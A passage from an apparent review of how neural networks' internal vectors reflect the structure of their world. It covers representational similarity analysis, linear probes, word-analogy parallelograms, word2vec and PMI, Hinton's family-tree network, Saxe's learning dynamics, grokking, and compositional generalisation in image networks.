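The first network gets the answer by subtracting its second unit from its first, and the second network by adding its two units. Both are always right, but the first gives Bob alone and Jilly alone the same vector, while the second gives "nobody" and "both" the same vector. Their distance tables have a correlation of about −0.79. Hermann and Lampinen's *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) uses a case like this to show that the distance tables of two correct networks can correlate negatively. Large networks probably contain units of both kinds, which would explain why the tables of trained networks usually correlate positively.

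The imbalance doesn't always favour the easy property, so researchers cannot simply correct for it. In one experiment on image networks with connections that skip layers, object shape accounted for most variance, although the networks learned shape more slowly than any other property.

Redundant units can also distort the distances. If a network contains four copies of a unit, differences in that unit count twice as much as they would with one copy, because the distance is the square root of the summed squared differences. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) reports that task-irrelevant parts of the vectors can completely dominate RSA and make functionally equivalent networks look unrelated. It also describes ways to remove these parts before comparing networks.

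*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) shows mathematically that simple linear networks can have similar vectors but compute different functions, or compute the same function with different vectors. The vectors can vary much less in networks that keep working when noise disturbs their weights, and they have to reflect the task. A good match is therefore more informative in a network that is known to be robust. The small-world studies could test robustness by adding noise to the weights.

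### Training a decoder

A decoder, or probe, is a small separate model that learns to recover a known fact from a network's vectors while the network stays fixed. For example, it might take the vector a network produced for a sentence and predict whether the players are outside. The researcher trains it on some items and tests it on others.

It is essential to test the decoder on events it wasn't trained on. A linear decoder multiplies each number in a vector by a weight and adds up the results. Each vector in the 2009 world has 150 numbers, so the decoder has 150 weights, but there are only 44 basic events. Unless some of the 44 vectors are weighted sums of others, the decoder can fit any labels, including random ones, so its score on the training events doesn't show how the vectors are arranged.

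The arrangement of the vectors matters when the decoder is tested on events it has not seen. As in the example with the coats, what the decoder learned from soccer carries over to another outdoor game only if the vectors for the two games overlap. Decoding withheld items is therefore a fairly good test of whether a code is analogical.

Researchers often withhold sentences rather than events, so the decoder is tested on new sentences about soccer after training on others about soccer. It may then have memorised a label for each event. To detect this, researchers can give every event a random label and retrain the decoder. If it does about as well as before, it was memorising.

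A powerful decoder can also compute structure that the network never computed. Suppose the vectors record only whether Bob is inside and whether Jilly is inside. A decoder with an intermediate layer can learn to report whether exactly one of them is inside, even if the network has never combined the two facts. A linear decoder cannot do this, so researchers usually prefer linear ones. Conklin (2025) objects in *Information Structure in Mappings* that decoders, linear or not, show only what one can predict from the vectors and how complex a decoder that prediction needs, and do not directly describe how the vectors are organised.

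To show that training organised the vectors, a decoder has to do clearly better on the trained network than on an untrained copy. Lampinen and colleagues could decode their easy property with at least 98% accuracy from a network whose weights were still random, because random weights scramble the inputs but preserve much of the information in them. This problem is probably worse in small worlds, where sentences state many of the facts outright. A decoder that recovers Bob's location from the vector for "Bob plays outside" may only be detecting the word "outside".

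A decoder's failure isn't conclusive either. Lampinen and colleagues give the extreme example of homomorphic encryption, which computes on encrypted data without decrypting it and produces an encrypted result that decrypts to the same answer as the ordinary computation. A system that worked this way could combine parts systematically while its internal codes looked like noise. Such encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and there is no reason to expect ordinary networks to develop it, so the example shows only that orderly behaviour doesn't logically require orderly vectors.

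### Testing for parallelograms

Directions can carry structure too. Suppose that the vector for a person playing a game is the sum of a vector for the person and a vector for the game. Let Charlie be (1, 0), Heidi (0, 2), chess (3, 1) and soccer (1, 4). Then:

| | Chess | Soccer |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie plays | (4, 1) | (2, 4) |
| Heidi plays | (3, 3) | (1, 6) |

Going from Charlie to Heidi adds (−1, 2) in both columns, so the four vectors are the corners of a parallelogram. The parallelogram test detects this additive structure, which would be very useful for unseen combinations because the fourth corner can be calculated from the other three.

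Even vectors designed to match the world's co-occurrences may not form parallelograms. In the situation space, the vector for "p and q" is the elementwise product of the vectors for p and q, not their sum. Let "Charlie wins" be (0.8, 0.2), "Heidi wins" (0.2, 0.6), soccer (1, 0.5) and chess (0.5, 1). Going from Charlie's victory to Heidi's then adds (−0.6, 0.2) in soccer but (−0.3, 0.4) in chess. If Charlie loves chess and Heidi doesn't, we wouldn't expect the difference between the two players to be the same in every game.

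The test became popular with word vectors that programs such as word2vec and GloVe compute from large bodies of text. For the puzzle "king is to queen as man is to what?", one subtracts the vector for "king" from that for "queen", adds the vector for "man", and looks for the word closest to the result. (The question here is whether the vectors have additive structure, and the puzzle is only a way to find out.)

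Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, found that this procedure depends heavily on excluding the three given words from the possible answers, as researchers normally do. Without that rule, the closest word was the third word of the puzzle 93% of the time, which amounts to answering "man". With the rule, a close neighbour of "man" may be chosen even if the direction from "king" to "queen" contributed nothing.

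Linzen therefore added baselines that ignored the direction. For plurals, choosing the nearest neighbour of the third word was right 70% of the time, because "bananas" is close to "banana". Even moving in the opposite direction succeeded 45% of the time. Linzen also reversed the puzzles, which should not affect accuracy if the difference between a city and its state is consistent. Accuracy for American cities fell from 69% when the state was missing to 17% when the city was. Many cities share a state, so their differences from it cannot all be equal.

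The raw score can rank sets of vectors in the wrong order. Of the three sets Linzen compared, the one with the lowest overall accuracy, 53%, beat the baselines by the widest margin and so gave the best evidence of consistent directions. In a small world, researchers can avoid some of these problems by comparing the difference vectors directly instead of searching for the nearest word.

### Analogies by people and language models

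Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed the parallelogram in 1973 as a theory of how people think, and had some success with the names of animals. Peterson, Chen and Griffiths (2020) tested it on a much larger scale in *Parallelograms revisited*. They asked several hundred people to complete word analogies and compared the answers with the predictions of several rules.

A rule that ignored the first two words and ranked answers by their similarity to the third did better overall than the parallelogram. With GloVe vectors, it gave the better rank to about 57% of the answers that the two rules ranked differently. The parallelogram was relatively good at predicting the most common answer to each puzzle.

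People might have relied on similarity because finding a precise analogy takes effort, so in a second experiment participants rated how alike two given relations were. The parallelogram predicted these ratings well for some relations, such as the one between a farmer and a tractor. For others, including synonyms and opposites, the directions of the difference vectors did not predict the ratings at all.

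Two further experiments found patterns in people's judgments that distances between difference vectors cannot reproduce. People rated the similarity of "angry is to smile" and "exhausted is to run" at 4.76 out of 7 on average when they saw the pairs in that order, but only 2.36 in the reverse order. The distance between two difference vectors is the same in either order. People also tend to accept that a nurse is to a patient as a mother is to a baby, and that a mother is to a baby as a frog is to a tadpole, but not that a nurse is to a patient as a frog is to a tadpole. Mother and baby are related by both caring and parenthood, and a single difference vector cannot represent the two relations separately.

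Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, suspected that people's answers were at fault, not the theory. They gave the same 846 puzzles to six language models and asked people to rate the answers. On average, raters preferred the answers from five of the models to people's answers, mainly because people had given many weak ones. When a model's answers fitted the parallelogram in GloVe better than people's did, its advantage in the ratings tended to be larger. This was not the case when its answers were more similar to the third word.

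Similarity to the third word still gave both people's and models' answers a better average rank than the parallelogram did. Liu and colleagues point out that a few complete misses distort this average. 1% of people's answers accounted for half of the parallelogram's average rank. The parallelogram did better near the top of the list, where a prediction is useful.

The study modestly supports the parallelogram as a partial description of what makes an analogy good. Even after Liu and colleagues had adjusted the GloVe vectors to form better parallelograms, how closely an analogy fitted a parallelogram had a correlation of only 0.24 with people's ratings. The study gives no reason to think that anyone solves analogies by completing parallelograms. The models' answers fitted the parallelogram, but when Liu and colleagues looked for parallelograms in the internal vectors of four of the models,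 these predicted the ratings much less well than GloVe's did.

### Structure that the network may not use

Each of these methods can find structure in a network's vectors that the network doesn't use. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) notes that comparing two systems by RSA is different from establishing that a system represents a feature. Conklin cites work in which no existing measure of a model's internal vectors could predict the model's behaviour.

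The network with one number for the place and one for the winner shows that vectors can mirror a domain without that structure affecting the network's answers. The distances between its four vectors match the places almost perfectly, a linear decoder could recover the place every time, and the vectors form an exact parallelogram. But the only output unit reads the second number, so reversing or deleting the first would not change any answer. Deleting the second would hardly alter the distances, but the network could no longer identify the winner.

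## Whether networks form such vectors from co-occurrence alone

Frank and colleagues trained their sentence networks to produce vectors that already matched the small world. Even the self-organising map that made those vectors only compressed a table whose rows already overlapped in the right places. Their view would have stronger support if a network began with arbitrary codes, received only a record of which things occur together, and still formed vectors that match the world.

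### Two families of the same shape

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, tried this with a small world of 24 people, 12 in an English family and 12 in an Italian one. The two family trees have exactly the same shape. The network receives a person and one of 12 relationships, such as "Colin" and "father", and has to switch on the output unit for the right person. If there are several right answers, as with Colin's two uncles, it has to switch on the unit for each.

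Each person has a separate input unit, so any two people are equally similar at the input. The signal then passes through a group of only six units, whose activity is the network's embedding of the person. In Hinton's example of how good embeddings would help, one of the six units is active for old people, and the network has learned that spouses are about the same age. Once it has learned enough about a new person, Jane, to switch on the unit for "old", it will predict that her husband is old too. It could not apply the rule about ages if Jane had a random code.

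The two trees yield 104 questions. Hinton withheld four and trained the network on the other 100. It then got at least three of the four right, with 24 people to choose from. Fermat's Library's *learning distributed representations of concepts*, an annotated copy of the paper, explains why simple counting would fail. Training had paired the person in each test question with various other people but never with the right answer, so the correlation between the unit for that person and the unit for the right answer was negative.

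Of the six units Hinton examined, one separated English from Italian people, another encoded the generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. The input contained none of this explicitly. Apart from the unit for nationality, each English person had nearly the same code as the Italian in the same position. Their codes became similar because the same relationships connected them to people who also had similar codes. They can't have become similar by appearing together, because no fact in the training data mentions both an English person and an Italian.

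The narrow layer helped by pushing the network towards shared features, since six units can't give each of 24 people a separate unit. The test also had only four questions. Paccanaro and Hinton later developed Linear Relational Embedding, which represents each relationship as a matrix that turns one person's vector into another's. It generalised better on family relationships than any previously published method.

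### Broad distinctions first

Hinton showed that a network can find the structure of its world, but not why it does so or in what order. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, worked out both for a deep linear network. It has one input unit for each item, a hidden layer, and one output unit for each property. Here is a small world of the kind they use:

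| Property | canary | salmon | oak | rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, splits any such table into patterns that add up to the whole. Each pattern links a grouping of the items to a grouping of the properties and has a strength, s. The strongest pattern in this table is what all four items have in common (s = √7, about 2.65). The next separates animals from plants (s = √3, about 1.73). Of the two weakest, one separates the canary from the salmon and the other separates the oak from the rose (s = 1 for both).

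Saxe and colleagues proved that a network with very small random starting weights learns each pattern separately, and that the time this takes is about:

t = (τ / s) × ln(s / ε)

Here ε is the strength of the pattern in the network at the start, and τ depends on the learning rate. If ε is 0.01, the network needs 2.1τ to learn what all the items share, 3.0τ to separate animals from plants, and 4.6τ to learn the finer distinctions. A network without a hidden layer would learn all of them at about the same time, between 4.6τ and 5.6τ, because its formula does not divide by s. The hidden layer changes the course of learning but not the final predictions.

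This order of learning produces temporary errors that no single fact in the data supports. When the network has learned the first two patterns but not the finer ones, the canary and the salmon have the same hidden vector, and the network's output for "flies" is 0.5 for both. Once the network separates them, the salmon's value falls back to 0. Saxe and colleagues compare this to children who believe for a while that worms have bones.

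By the end of training, the canary's hidden vector is 1.41 from the salmon's and 1.65 from the oak's, although their input codes were all equally far apart. So in this simple case, learning alone can provably make vectors match a world, but the proof depends on small starting weights. With larger ones, the first layer can stretch the hidden vectors in almost any way, as long as the second layer undoes the stretching. The network would then make the same predictions, but the distances between its hidden vectors would reveal little about the world.

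Some structure is also too weak to learn. For a category hidden in a large, noisy table, Saxe and colleagues define its coherence as:

C = [(p − q)² / (q(1 − q))] × [(k × m) / √(N × M)]

The category has k items and m properties, out of N items and M properties in total. Its members have each of its properties with probability p, and the background probability is q. If the category's coherence, C, is 1 or less, the network does not learn it. In a table of 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, with p = 1 and q = 0.5, a category of 40 items and 40 properties has a coherence of 1.26, so the network learns it, although imperfectly. A category of 30 items and 30 properties has a coherence of 0.71, so the network does not learn it.

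*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to networks that predict the next word, and describes concepts as the main patterns in the statistics of their training data. It also shows that the order in which a network learns these patterns depends on the error measure used in training. With a suitable weighting of the errors, the network learns them all at the same time.

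### Learning words from their neighbours

Saxe and colleagues' network receives each item's properties. Text doesn't list these properties, but according to the distributional hypothesis, an idea from the 1950s, words with similar meanings appear among similar words. If so, a network could learn from a word's neighbours instead.

*Self-Organizing Word Representations for Fast Sentence Processing* (Frank, 2007) tested this with an artificial language of 71 words. Each word began with a random vector, which fed into a reservoir with fixed random weights. Each new word in a sentence changed the reservoir's state, and the learning rule adjusted the word's vector slightly to make that change smaller. The rule contained no information about nouns or verbs.

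Frank divided the average distance between words of different classes by the average distance between words of the same class. The ratio was about 1 before training and more than doubled over repeated passes through 5,000 sentences. The four proper names formed a cluster, as did the singular verbs. But singular and plural nouns remained mixed, because the rule uses only what comes before a word, and in this language the same words can precede both kinds of noun.

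Frank's network therefore organised its own vectors, but by word class and not, as in the situation vectors, by what happens together.

### From counts to parallelograms

The simplest way to capture more than word classes is to count how often each pair of words meets. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, give an invented example:

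| | paws | bark | wing |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 50 | 77 | 3 |
| cat | 48 | 4 | 2 |
| bird | 0 | 10 | 47 |

The raw counts are misleading because "dog" and "cat" co-occur with "paws" about equally often, but "dog" has far more co-occurrences in total. If words co-occurred at random in proportion to their totals, "dog" would co-occur with "paws" about 53 times and "cat" about 22 times. The ratio of the actual count to the expected count is 0.9 for "dog" and 2.2 for "cat". The logarithm of this ratio is called the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a pair of words. It is zero if the pair co-occurs as often as expected by chance and positive if it co-occurs more often.

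The same ratio can be computed for events. In the eight observations from the world with chess, people played soccer in three and were outside in four, including all three with soccer. If the two were independent, they would coincide in 3/8 × 4/8, or 3/16, of the observations. They coincide in 3/8, so the ratio is 2. The ratio is the same in both directions, but multiplying it by the probability of "outside" (0.5) or of soccer (0.375) gives the two belief values, 1 and 0.75.

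Word2vec learns its vectors directly from a text, without building such a table. When two words occur near each other, it adjusts their vectors to increase their inner product, the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. For pairs of words chosen at random, it reduces the inner product. Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that the ideal inner products are essentially the PMI values. Reproducing them all would take much longer vectors than anyone uses, so word2vec approximately factorises the table by finding short vectors whose inner products are close to the entries.

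Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, worked out which approximation a close relative of word2vec finds. If r is the ratio to chance, this version factorises a table with the entries:

2(r − 1) / (r + 1)

For ratios near 1, the formula nearly equals the logarithm. A ratio of 2 gives 0.67, while its natural logarithm is 0.69. The two differ most for words that never occur together, such as "bird" and "paws", where the logarithm is minus infinity and the formula gives −2.

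The vectors keep only the strongest patterns in this table. Training from small starting weights adds the patterns one at a time, strongest first, as in Saxe and colleagues' network. In vectors trained on two billion words of Wikipedia, the first three patterns corresponded to biography, government and geography.

Factorising this table directly solved 66.3% of the puzzles in a standard analogy test, compared with 68.0% for word2vec. Factorising the PMI table solved only 8.4%, because the result mostly reflects the extreme values of word pairs that rarely occur together.

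This explains where the vectors come from, but not why they form parallelograms. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, assume that each word has a set of attributes, such as gender and rank, and that each attribute affects the word's neighbours independently of the others. Consider a single neighbour, "prince". Suppose that masculine words meet it twice as often as chance predicts and feminine words half as often. Suppose also that royal rank multiplies the rate by 3 and common rank by 1. Because the effects are independent, they multiply:

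| Word | Factor for gender | Factor for rank | Ratio to chance | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 2 | 3 | 6 | 1.79 |
| queen | 1/2 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| man | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.69 |
| woman | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.69 |

The ratios for "king" and "queen" differ by 4.5, and those for "man" and "woman" by 1.5. But the logarithms of the ratios differ by log 4, or 1.39, in both cases. Taking logarithms turns the product of the factors into a sum, so the contribution of rank (log 3 for "king" and "queen", log 1 for "man" and "woman") cancels in the subtraction.

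The same cancellation occurs for every other neighbour, whatever its factors. If the inner products of the word vectors reproduce the logarithms exactly, the vector king − queen − man + woman has an inner product of zero with every neighbour's vector. If the neighbours' vectors also span the whole space, this vector must be zero, so king − queen equals man − woman and the four word vectors form a parallelogram.

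In Korchinski and colleagues' model, this holds however strong or weak the attributes are. Eight two-valued attributes give 256 possible words, but nine directions are enough to reproduce the whole table of logarithms. On real text, Korchinski and colleagues add a small constant to each ratio before taking the logarithm, which removes the extreme values that spoil a direct factorisation. The logarithms then produced better analogies on Wikipedia than the raw ratios.

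If attributes interact, the parallelogram is no longer exact. For example, if "queen" co-occurred with "prince" three times as often as expected by chance instead of 1.5 times, the difference between "queen" and "king" would shrink to log 2, while the difference between "man" and "woman" stayed at log 4. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) gives exact conditions on co-occurrence for an analogy to hold, and *Analogies Explained* (2019) derives explicit terms for the error. Small worlds have many such interactions, such as Charlie's liking for chess, so even a network that has learned its world well may not form perfect parallelograms.

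The theory also explains why accuracy on analogies hardly fell when Korchinski and colleagues removed from their Wikipedia table every word pair that illustrates the relation, such as "king" with "queen" and "man" with "woman". In the model, with d attributes, the deletions disturb the main patterns by an amount of the order of 2^(d/2), while the patterns have strengths of the order of 2^d. For 12 attributes, that is 64 against 4,096. Analogies in a 12-attribute model still worked well after they added noise and kept only 15% of the words, which removes over 97% of the table. The difference between "king" and "queen" therefore comes mainly from how each co-occurs with all the other words, and only a little from how often they occur together.

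### Circles, maps and colours

Gender has two values in this model, but months and places vary continuously. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) show in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that the vectors for such words should form curves. They assume that how often two months appear together in text, relative to chance, depends only on how far apart they are in the year, so January and February should appear together as often, relative to chance, as June and July. Counts from Wikipedia fit this assumption well.

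As a small example, suppose that each season has an entry of 1 with itself, 0.2 with its two neighbours and −0.4 with the opposite season. Leaving aside the component all four share, the two strongest patterns place the seasons at evenly spaced points on a circle: winter at (0.84, 0), spring at (0, 0.84), summer at (−0.84, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.84). A third, much weaker direction moves winter and summer up by 0.22 and spring and autumn down by the same amount. With 12 months, there are more of these weak directions, and they add ripples to the circle.

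The theory predicts an open curve for years, because they do not repeat, and a curved sheet for places. Karkada and colleagues found the circle of months and the curve of years in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the internal vectors of large language models. For the 48 contiguous US states, values along the main directions varied slowly across the map, so neighbouring states had similar values. Low-dimensional word vectors reflected the geography more accurately than higher-dimensional ones, probably because stronger compression removes noise.

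Gurnee and Tegmark found in 2024 that a linear decoder can recover the latitude and longitude of places, and the dates of historical events, from the vectors of language models. Karkada and colleagues' theory explains why this works. The main directions are waves that rise and fall slowly along the timeline or across the map, and adding enough of them together can approximate a straight line. They also prove an upper bound on the squared error of a decoder that uses r directions. The bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/r for a timeline and 1/√r for a map.

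The evidence on colour is weaker. Karkada and colleagues cite studies in which language models represented hues in a circle, and they suggest that text statistics explain this too, but their own experiments cover only time and space. Colour would be an interesting test because wavelengths of light run along a line from red to violet, and the circle closes only because people see purple as lying between red and blue. If text alone produces the circle, the vectors match human perception of colour rather than the physics of light.

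The theory also predicts that the vectors for the months will form a circle even without the co-occurrence statistics for pairs of months, which seem to produce it. Karkada and colleagues removed those entries from a table of 25,000 words and computed vectors of 1,000 numbers from the rest. The months still lay on a circle in the right order (leaving out "May", which has other uses), and the inner products of their vectors came close to the deleted entries. Other words had supplied the missing information, as "ski" appears near "December" more often than near "August", while "beach" does the opposite. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

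### Items that never met

After the deletions, the months still shared many neighbours. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) studied facts without this redundancy. Researchers often think of a network's memory for such facts as a lookup table, in which each item has an arbitrary code and a separate set of weights records which codes go together. The table shows which items are next to A, but it contains no direct information about items further away.

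The experiment used a graph in which many paths of equal length lead away from a central node and never meet again. The networks memorised which nodes are next to each other. For 75% of the paths, they also learned to name the first node after the centre when given only the last node. They were then tested on the same task for the remaining paths.

To solve the test with a lookup table, a network would have to trace the path back one node at a time, for up to ten steps, without outputting the nodes in between. Training did not show the networks these intermediate steps, and the time needed to learn such a chain should grow exponentially with its length. Yet on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, transformers and Mamba, a different architecture for sequences, named the first node of unseen paths with up to 100% accuracy. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze the embeddings, so that the network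 could not rearrange them, models failed at this kind of task.

The embeddings of the first and last nodes of a path were closer to each other than to those of other paths. For the unseen paths, these two nodes had never appeared together in training. The same arrangement formed when the networks learned only which nodes are next to each other, so it did not depend on training to find paths.

A row of five items, A to E, in which only adjacent items ever appear together, shows how this is possible. Apart from a pattern that is the same for all five, the strongest pattern in this graph gives them the values 0.95, 0.59, 0, −0.59 and −0.95. A is therefore closer to C than to E, although it never appeared with either. A table of single steps contains this information because its strongest patterns also dominate the tables for two, three or more steps. A network that keeps mainly the strongest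 patterns will therefore place items according to the whole graph.

It is less clear why networks form an orderly arrangement when a lookup table would fit the training data equally well. Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested and rejected several explanations. The networks had room for a lookup table, since on small graphs they could learn all the facts with frozen embeddings. The table was also easier to learn. On one tiny graph, a wide network formed a lookup table in two training steps, while the orderly arrangement took about 100. The orderly arrangement is not much more compact either, because for graphs like these a lookup table is at most twice as complex.

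In a very simple model with only an embedding layer, they traced the arrangement to the usual training objective for predicting the next item, which gradually removes the weaker patterns even if the vectors are long enough to keep them all. They leave the question open for transformers, whose embeddings were also less orderly than the simple model's, perhaps because part of the lookup table remains alongside the arrangement.

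These experiments are good evidence that networks can go beyond the co-occurrences in their data. But the experiments used artificial graphs, and for the large ones the training data had to include each connection in both directions. Results on similar multi-step reasoning in natural language have been mixed. Storing facts by position may also lead a network to infer unsupported links between nearby items.

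### How well text matches the world

The training facts in these small worlds are true and fix the structure that the network should find, but a language model trained only on text gets its information about the world second-hand. Coelho Mollo and Millière recall Harnad's example of trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, where characters lead only to more characters. They point out that a language model is better off in one respect, because patterns in how people use words shape its vectors, whereas the dictionary's symbols are arbitrary.

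People don't write about things in proportion to how often they happen. Writers specify "indoor soccer" because soccer is usually played outdoors, and they leave the usual setting unstated. A network that learned only from such phrases might associate soccer more strongly with being indoors than outdoors. Co-occurrence can also misrepresent distances on a map, since two distant states with the same industry or role in elections may appear together in text more often than their distance suggests.

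Words with several meanings distort the counts as well. In Grindrod and colleagues' invented table, "bird" appears with "bark" ten times, and some of these might refer to tree bark. Word2vec has to combine both meanings of "bark" in one vector, but language models can use the surrounding words to separate them. Karkada and colleagues found that when a prompt made clear that "May" was a month, the arrangement of the months' vectors became more circular from one layer to the next.

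Grindrod and colleagues mention two doubts about whether such statistics amount to meaning. One is that the statistics only simulate some effects of meaning. The other is that a word's meaning determines how people use it, so a model that learns from usage is reverse-engineering a meaning that already exists. The second doubt is easier to reconcile with the circles and maps, because the people who write the texts know the calendar and the map, and that knowledge affects which words they put together.

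Even a complete and truthful text about a small world could produce vectors that differ from situation vectors. Word2vec normally gives each word two vectors, one for when it is the central word and one for when it is a neighbour. Words with similar neighbours get similar central vectors, even if they never appear near each other. So "inside" and "outside" can have central vectors that are close together, even though their situation vectors are not. The 2025 proof by Karkada and colleagues covers only the version in which a word's two vectors are the same. In that version, the inner product of "inside" and "outside" would tend to be negative if the two words rarely appeared near each other.

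## Whether generalisation rises and falls with the structure

Networks often form orderly vectors on their own, but they may not need them to generalise. If generalisation depends on this structure, a network should begin to handle unseen combinations when the structure appears, and networks with more of it should do better. Such a correlation can't prove dependence, because varied training data might produce both. But if networks with good structure often failed on unseen combinations, the structure would not be enough for generalisation.

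### Sums on a line

*Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) looked for a connection between structure and generalisation in a network that learns addition. The network has an embedding for each number, which starts out random. Given two numbers, it adds their embeddings, and its decoder turns the result into an answer. The answers also have arbitrary codes, so nothing in the data shows that 7 comes after 6.

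Suppose training places the embeddings at equal distances along a line, so that the embedding of the number k is a + k × b for some fixed vectors a and b. The embeddings of 3 and 4 then add up to 2a + 7b, and so do those of 2 and 5. Since the decoder receives the same vector for both pairs, a network that has learned 3 + 4 must also give the right answer to 2 + 5. The embeddings of 2, 3, 4 and 5 are the corners of a parallelogram, which is flat because all four lie on the same line.

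Training creates such parallelograms if the training data include two sums with the same answer. A decoder that gives different outputs for different vectors can get both sums right only if the sums have the same vector, so training has to move the embeddings until the two vectors match.

Liu and colleagues measured the structure as the share of all possible parallelograms that the embeddings form. For example, the numbers from 0 to 3 allow three parallelograms: 0 + 2 with 1 + 1, 0 + 3 with 1 + 2, and 1 + 3 with 2 + 2. If the embeddings are at 0, 1, 2 and 3.5, only the first pair has equal sums, so the share is 1/3. A network trained on 1 + 1, 1 + 2 and 2 + 2 will get 0 + 2 right. But the embeddings of 0 and 3 add up to 3.5, halfway between the trained sums for 3 and 4, so the network could give either answer.

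The same reasoning predicts a network's accuracy from its embeddings alone, by checking which sums coincide with a sum from training. Liu and colleagues found that this prediction closely matched the actual accuracy on all sums, including the trained ones, for training sets of different sizes.

Liu and colleagues also predicted how much training data the structure needs. With the numbers from 0 to 9, there are 55 different sums and ten unknown positions on the line. The line's starting point and the spacing between numbers don't matter, so eight independent equations fix the rest. Each group of training sums with the same answer gives one equation fewer than it has members. A random 40% of the sums, which is 22, gives a little over eight equations on average. They predicted a threshold of about 40%, and in their experiments the time needed to form the parallelograms changed sharply at the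 same point.

The learning rates and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also affect whether the network generalises. With 45 sums for training and ten for testing, it generalised under some settings, only memorised the training sums under others, and sometimes failed to learn even those. Orderly embeddings formed only under the settings where it generalised. This is useful evidence because the structure and the accuracy varied together while the amount of training data stayed the same.

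But Liu and colleagues' design forces the network to rely on the structure. The decoder receives only the sum of the two numbers' embeddings, so a parallelogram guarantees the right answer almost by definition. Most networks can combine their inputs in other ways.

Liu and colleagues also trained a transformer, which has no such restriction, on modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock (9 + 5 is 2). Its embeddings formed a circle at about the time it began to generalise. This was a case of grokking, in which a network starts to do well on new items long after it has memorised the training items. *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) reports a similar sequence. The similarities between the network's embeddings showed no pattern at the start of training. Regular bands began to appear in the table of similarities at about the time the network had memorised its training data,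 and they became clearer as accuracy on new sums began to rise. The bands could therefore serve as an early sign of grokking.

The circle shows that exact parallelograms aren't always necessary. If the hours of a clock are points on a circle of radius 1, the vectors for 1 and 4 add up to a vector of length 1.41, and those for 2 and 3 to one of length 1.93. Both sums point in the same direction, so a decoder that uses only the direction can treat them as equal. Liu and colleagues compare this to dividing the plane into pizza slices. Whether the vectors have the right structure therefore depends on how the rest of the network uses them, and someone who counts only exact parallelograms could miss that structure.

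### Colours and shapes

Unlike numbers, which have a single order, images combine several properties. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis and colleagues trained image networks to recognise two properties at once, such as colour and shape. Each property had n possible values, and each value appeared in k combinations during training. The test used the remaining combinations. They made the conditions favourable to the networks, even choosing the version of each network that was most accurate on the test set.

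With three values per property and two training combinations for each value, the networks recognised the trained combinations almost perfectly. Their accuracy fell by 27 to 95% on unseen combinations, though in every dataset it fell much less for at least one property. For example, accuracy in recognising handwritten digits fell by about 78% when the digits appeared in new colours, while accuracy for the orientation of one set of shapes fell by only 3%.

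More images of the same combinations hardly helped. With four times as many, accuracy on unseen combinations was still 60 to 80% lower than on trained ones. This experiment was especially hard because each value appeared in only one combination. If every red object is a square and every square is red, the network can't learn from any number of images whether the label "red" refers to colour or shape. Experiments that raised the number of values or combinations are better evidence that variety matters, since both changes improved accuracy.

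Uselis and colleagues then examined how the networks' vectors changed as training covered more of the possible combinations. They measured additive structure with R², which is 1 if each vector is exactly the sum of one vector for its colour and one for its shape. They also trained a separate linear decoder on all combinations, to find out whether the information was present at all:

| Share of combinations in training | Decoder trained on all combinations | Additive structure | The network's own accuracy on unseen combinations |
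|---|---|---|---|
| under 10% | below 80% | little | at chance |
| 25 to 75% | 100% | beginning to form | 60 to 80% |
| over 75% | 100% | R² above 0.8 | above 90% on most datasets |

The decoder reached its maximum early, while accuracy on unseen combinations kept rising along with the additive structure. So it was not enough for the vectors to contain the information, and their arrangement seems to have mattered too. But the number of training combinations rose at the same time, which could have improved the structure and the accuracy separately.

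A proof in the same paper explains how the structure could help. Suppose that the training set contains these six of the nine combinations of three colours and three shapes:

| | Square | Circle | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | trained | trained | |
| Blue | | trained | trained |
| Green | trained | | trained |

If the vectors are additive, the vector for a green circle equals green triangle − blue triangle + blue circle, because the triangle and the blue cancel. A linear readout only multiplies and adds, so it follows the same arithmetic. If it has learned to output 1 for green things and 0 for others, its output for the green circle is 1 − 0 + 0 = 1, which is correct. Uselis and colleagues prove that two combinations per value are enough, however many values there are, if the vectors for different values are otherwise independent.

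The training combinations also have to form a connected chain, as they do in the table. If red and blue appeared only with squares and circles, and green and yellow only with triangles and stars, each colour and shape would still appear in two combinations, but this kind of calculation could not lead to a red triangle. Van der Velde and colleagues' training data was similarly disconnected, because it consisted of four separate groups of words.

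### Must the vectors be additive?

The proof shows that additive vectors can be enough for generalisation, but other arrangements might do equally well. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, argue that they can't, provided that generalisation meets three conditions:

- Divisibility: for every combination, there is a region of the vector space that the readout assigns to that combination.
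- Transferability: after training on any permitted set of combinations, the readout is right about all combinations.
- Stability: readouts trained on different permitted sets give the same probabilities for every input.

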